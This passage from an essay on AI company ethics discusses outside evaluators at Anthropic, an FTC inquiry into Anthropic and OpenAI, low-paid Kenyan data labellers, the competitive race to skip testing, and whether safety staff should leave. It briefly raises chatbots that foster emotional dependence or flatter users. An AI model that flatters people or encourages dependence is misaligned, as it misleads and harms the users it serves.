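Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. The access may be similar, but a bank can't ask its examiners to leave, and they can call on a regulator with legal powers. METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. The evaluators and the companies also hire from the same small group of experts. Benton left Anthropic to join METR, which makes him better informed about the company and perhaps more sympathetic to his old colleagues. The arrangement will have proved itself when an evaluator publishes findings that embarrass its host and still keeps its access. These agreements arose mainly from worries about dangerous capabilities and loss of control. A company that is serious about kindness and fairness could offer the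 same access to researchers who study wellbeing or discrimination.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, can investigate companies without their consent. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and CBS News reported that it wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs models, according to Axios. The commission hasn't shown that either company broke the law.

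The commission can act against deceptive or unfair practices. If a company advertises that its chatbot doesn't encourage emotional dependence, while its own tests show that it does, the commission could treat the advertisement as deceptive. This makes such promises legally enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less, or to promise only vague things like "care". A practice is legally unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A chatbot that gives slightly worse career advice to women might not qualify, though most people would call it unfair.

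### Staff and data workers

A company's values also apply to its treatment of the people who produce its training data. In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that Kenyan workers at the contractor Sama had labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI, taking home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. OpenAI used the labels to build a filter to keep such material away from ChatGPT's users, so protecting users depended on low-paid workers reading it. Some workers said that the reading had traumatised them and that the counselling was inadequate, which Sama disputed.

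An AI company shares responsibility for how its contractors treat workers, even if each can blame the other. OpenAI could say that Sama set the wages, and Sama could say that the contract limited what it could pay. But the AI company chooses the contractor and can require minimum pay, limits on daily exposure to harmful content, and paid counselling in the contract. It can also let workers complain to it directly. If it publishes those terms and pays for audits, outsiders can check whether the contractor keeps to them.

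Leaders also have a practical reason to treat workers fairly. A rater who earns a few cents per comparison has an incentive to skim, and may then prefer a reply that sounds warm to one that is correct. A safety team exhausted from working every weekend before a launch is also less likely to notice that a model's tone is slightly off.

### Whether a careful company has to keep pace

Leaders often defend a fast pace by arguing that a careful company that slows down will lose its influence to careless ones. Benton describes former colleagues who feel trapped because less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Thompson examined a similar excuse among public officials, that somebody else would have done it anyway, and didn't think it removed their responsibility. The argument could still be a reason to keep pace if doing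 so leads to a better result.

A simple model shows how competition puts pressure on companies to skip testing. Two companies share a market equally, and each decides whether to spend two extra months testing how its chatbot affects users. If only one company runs the tests, the other takes a tenth of the market from it. The table gives one company's share in each case.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips the tests |
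|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 50% | 40% |
| Company skips the tests | 60% | 50% |

The company gains ten points by skipping the tests, whatever the rival does. If both therefore skip them, each ends up with the same 50% as if both had tested, and their users get a worse product.

However, the company that tests alone still has 40% of the market, so it still has influence. The argument holds only if the losses compound. A company that lost a fifth of its share at each of five releases would fall from 50% to about 16%. This could happen, because revenue pays for the computing power that trains the next model. But a leader who relies on this argument should have figures for how much business a delay loses, and few have published any.

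The argument also assumes that the company is more careful than whoever would replace it. Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, observes that each American company claims to be the only one that would deploy the technology morally. At most one of them can be right. The company must also stay careful while keeping pace, and its keeping pace must not speed up the others more than its influence restrains them. Coxon and Robinson, who had both seen the pace from inside, doubt that a company can keep it and stay careful.

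Even a sound version of the argument would justify fewer decisions than leaders may want. Not sending nightly messages to lonely users, paying raters properly and giving free users correct medical information all cost money, but they don't delay the next model by two months. A leader who cites the race with China to defend an app's notifications is making an excuse. The same is true of a leader who gives the same argument whether the company is ahead or behind, can't name any circumstances in which the company would slow down, or can't point to a rival that changed its conduct because of the company's example. OpenAI did name such a circumstance in its 2018 charter, where it promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shared its values, and start helping it, if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first.

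If competition keeps a company from being careful, its leaders should want rules that bind everyone. In the model above, both companies would do better to test if skipping the tests carried a penalty worth more than ten points of market share. Altman and Amodei asked for something like this at the United Nations Security Council on 23 September 2026. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted common standards for testing and for dealing with misuse and loss of control. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed that companies couldn't prevent disaster by themselves. The American science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any new global structure to constrain AI, and China's ambassador said countries should be free to choose the technology they see fit.

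Asking was therefore not enough. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, criticized the companies' position at the same meeting. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that they admit their products pose catastrophic risks, offer no convincing technical solutions, and plead that they are locked in a race. Company leaders could go further by each promising to meet a certain standard as soon as their main rivals do, and letting an outside body check that they comply. Benton warns that companies that agree to restrain themselves together risk breaking competition law, so they would need legal protection from governments.

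Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) objects that Amodei conveniently favours the kind of regulation Anthropic can afford. A rule that required every start-up to pay for 2,500 hours of grading would indeed protect the largest companies. Lawmakers could avoid this by increasing a company's duties as its number of users grows. A leader's sincerity is easier to believe if the company supports rules that would hurt it more than its rivals.

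Countries can also make rules about kindness and fairness without waiting for the Security Council. If a country forbids chatbots to send emotional messages to children at night, the rule binds every company that sells there, wherever the company trains its models. If the authorities enforce it, no company gains an advantage over its rivals in that market by being less considerate.

### Leaving or staying

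Bengio doubts that governments will regulate in time, and in October 2026 he advised people who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. He argues that their safety work isn't slowing a dangerous race enough. He writes from experience of what he calls motivated reasoning, since for years he believed what he needed to believe to continue research he loved. He also has an interest in people taking his advice, because he runs LawZero, a non-profit that is building its own kind of safe AI and wants to recruit them. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work.

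Bengio grants that there are real reasons to stay, mainly that employees have far more information and resources than the public. An employee may also be able to prevent a specific harm. If the only tester who notices when a model flatters users resigns in protest, the next flattering model may reach the public. And if the most conscientious employees leave, the people who worry least will be left running the companies.

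People can stay for years for the same reasons and change nothing. Coxon told *Time*, in a passage Bengio quotes, that colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and thought the best they could do was "put their head down" and make their own work as safe as possible. Sanna Ali and colleagues' interviews with ethics workers show that a person without authority may achieve little that way. Respected safety staff can also make a company look more careful than it is.

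Someone deciding whether to stay could write down, before the pressure of the next launch, which decisions they changed in the past year and what would make them resign. A tester who delayed a harmful model by a month has a good case for staying. One who has raised the same concern at six launches and seen each go ahead on schedule should probably take Bengio's advice. A chief executive has less need to seek consolation or leave, because they can change the schedule.
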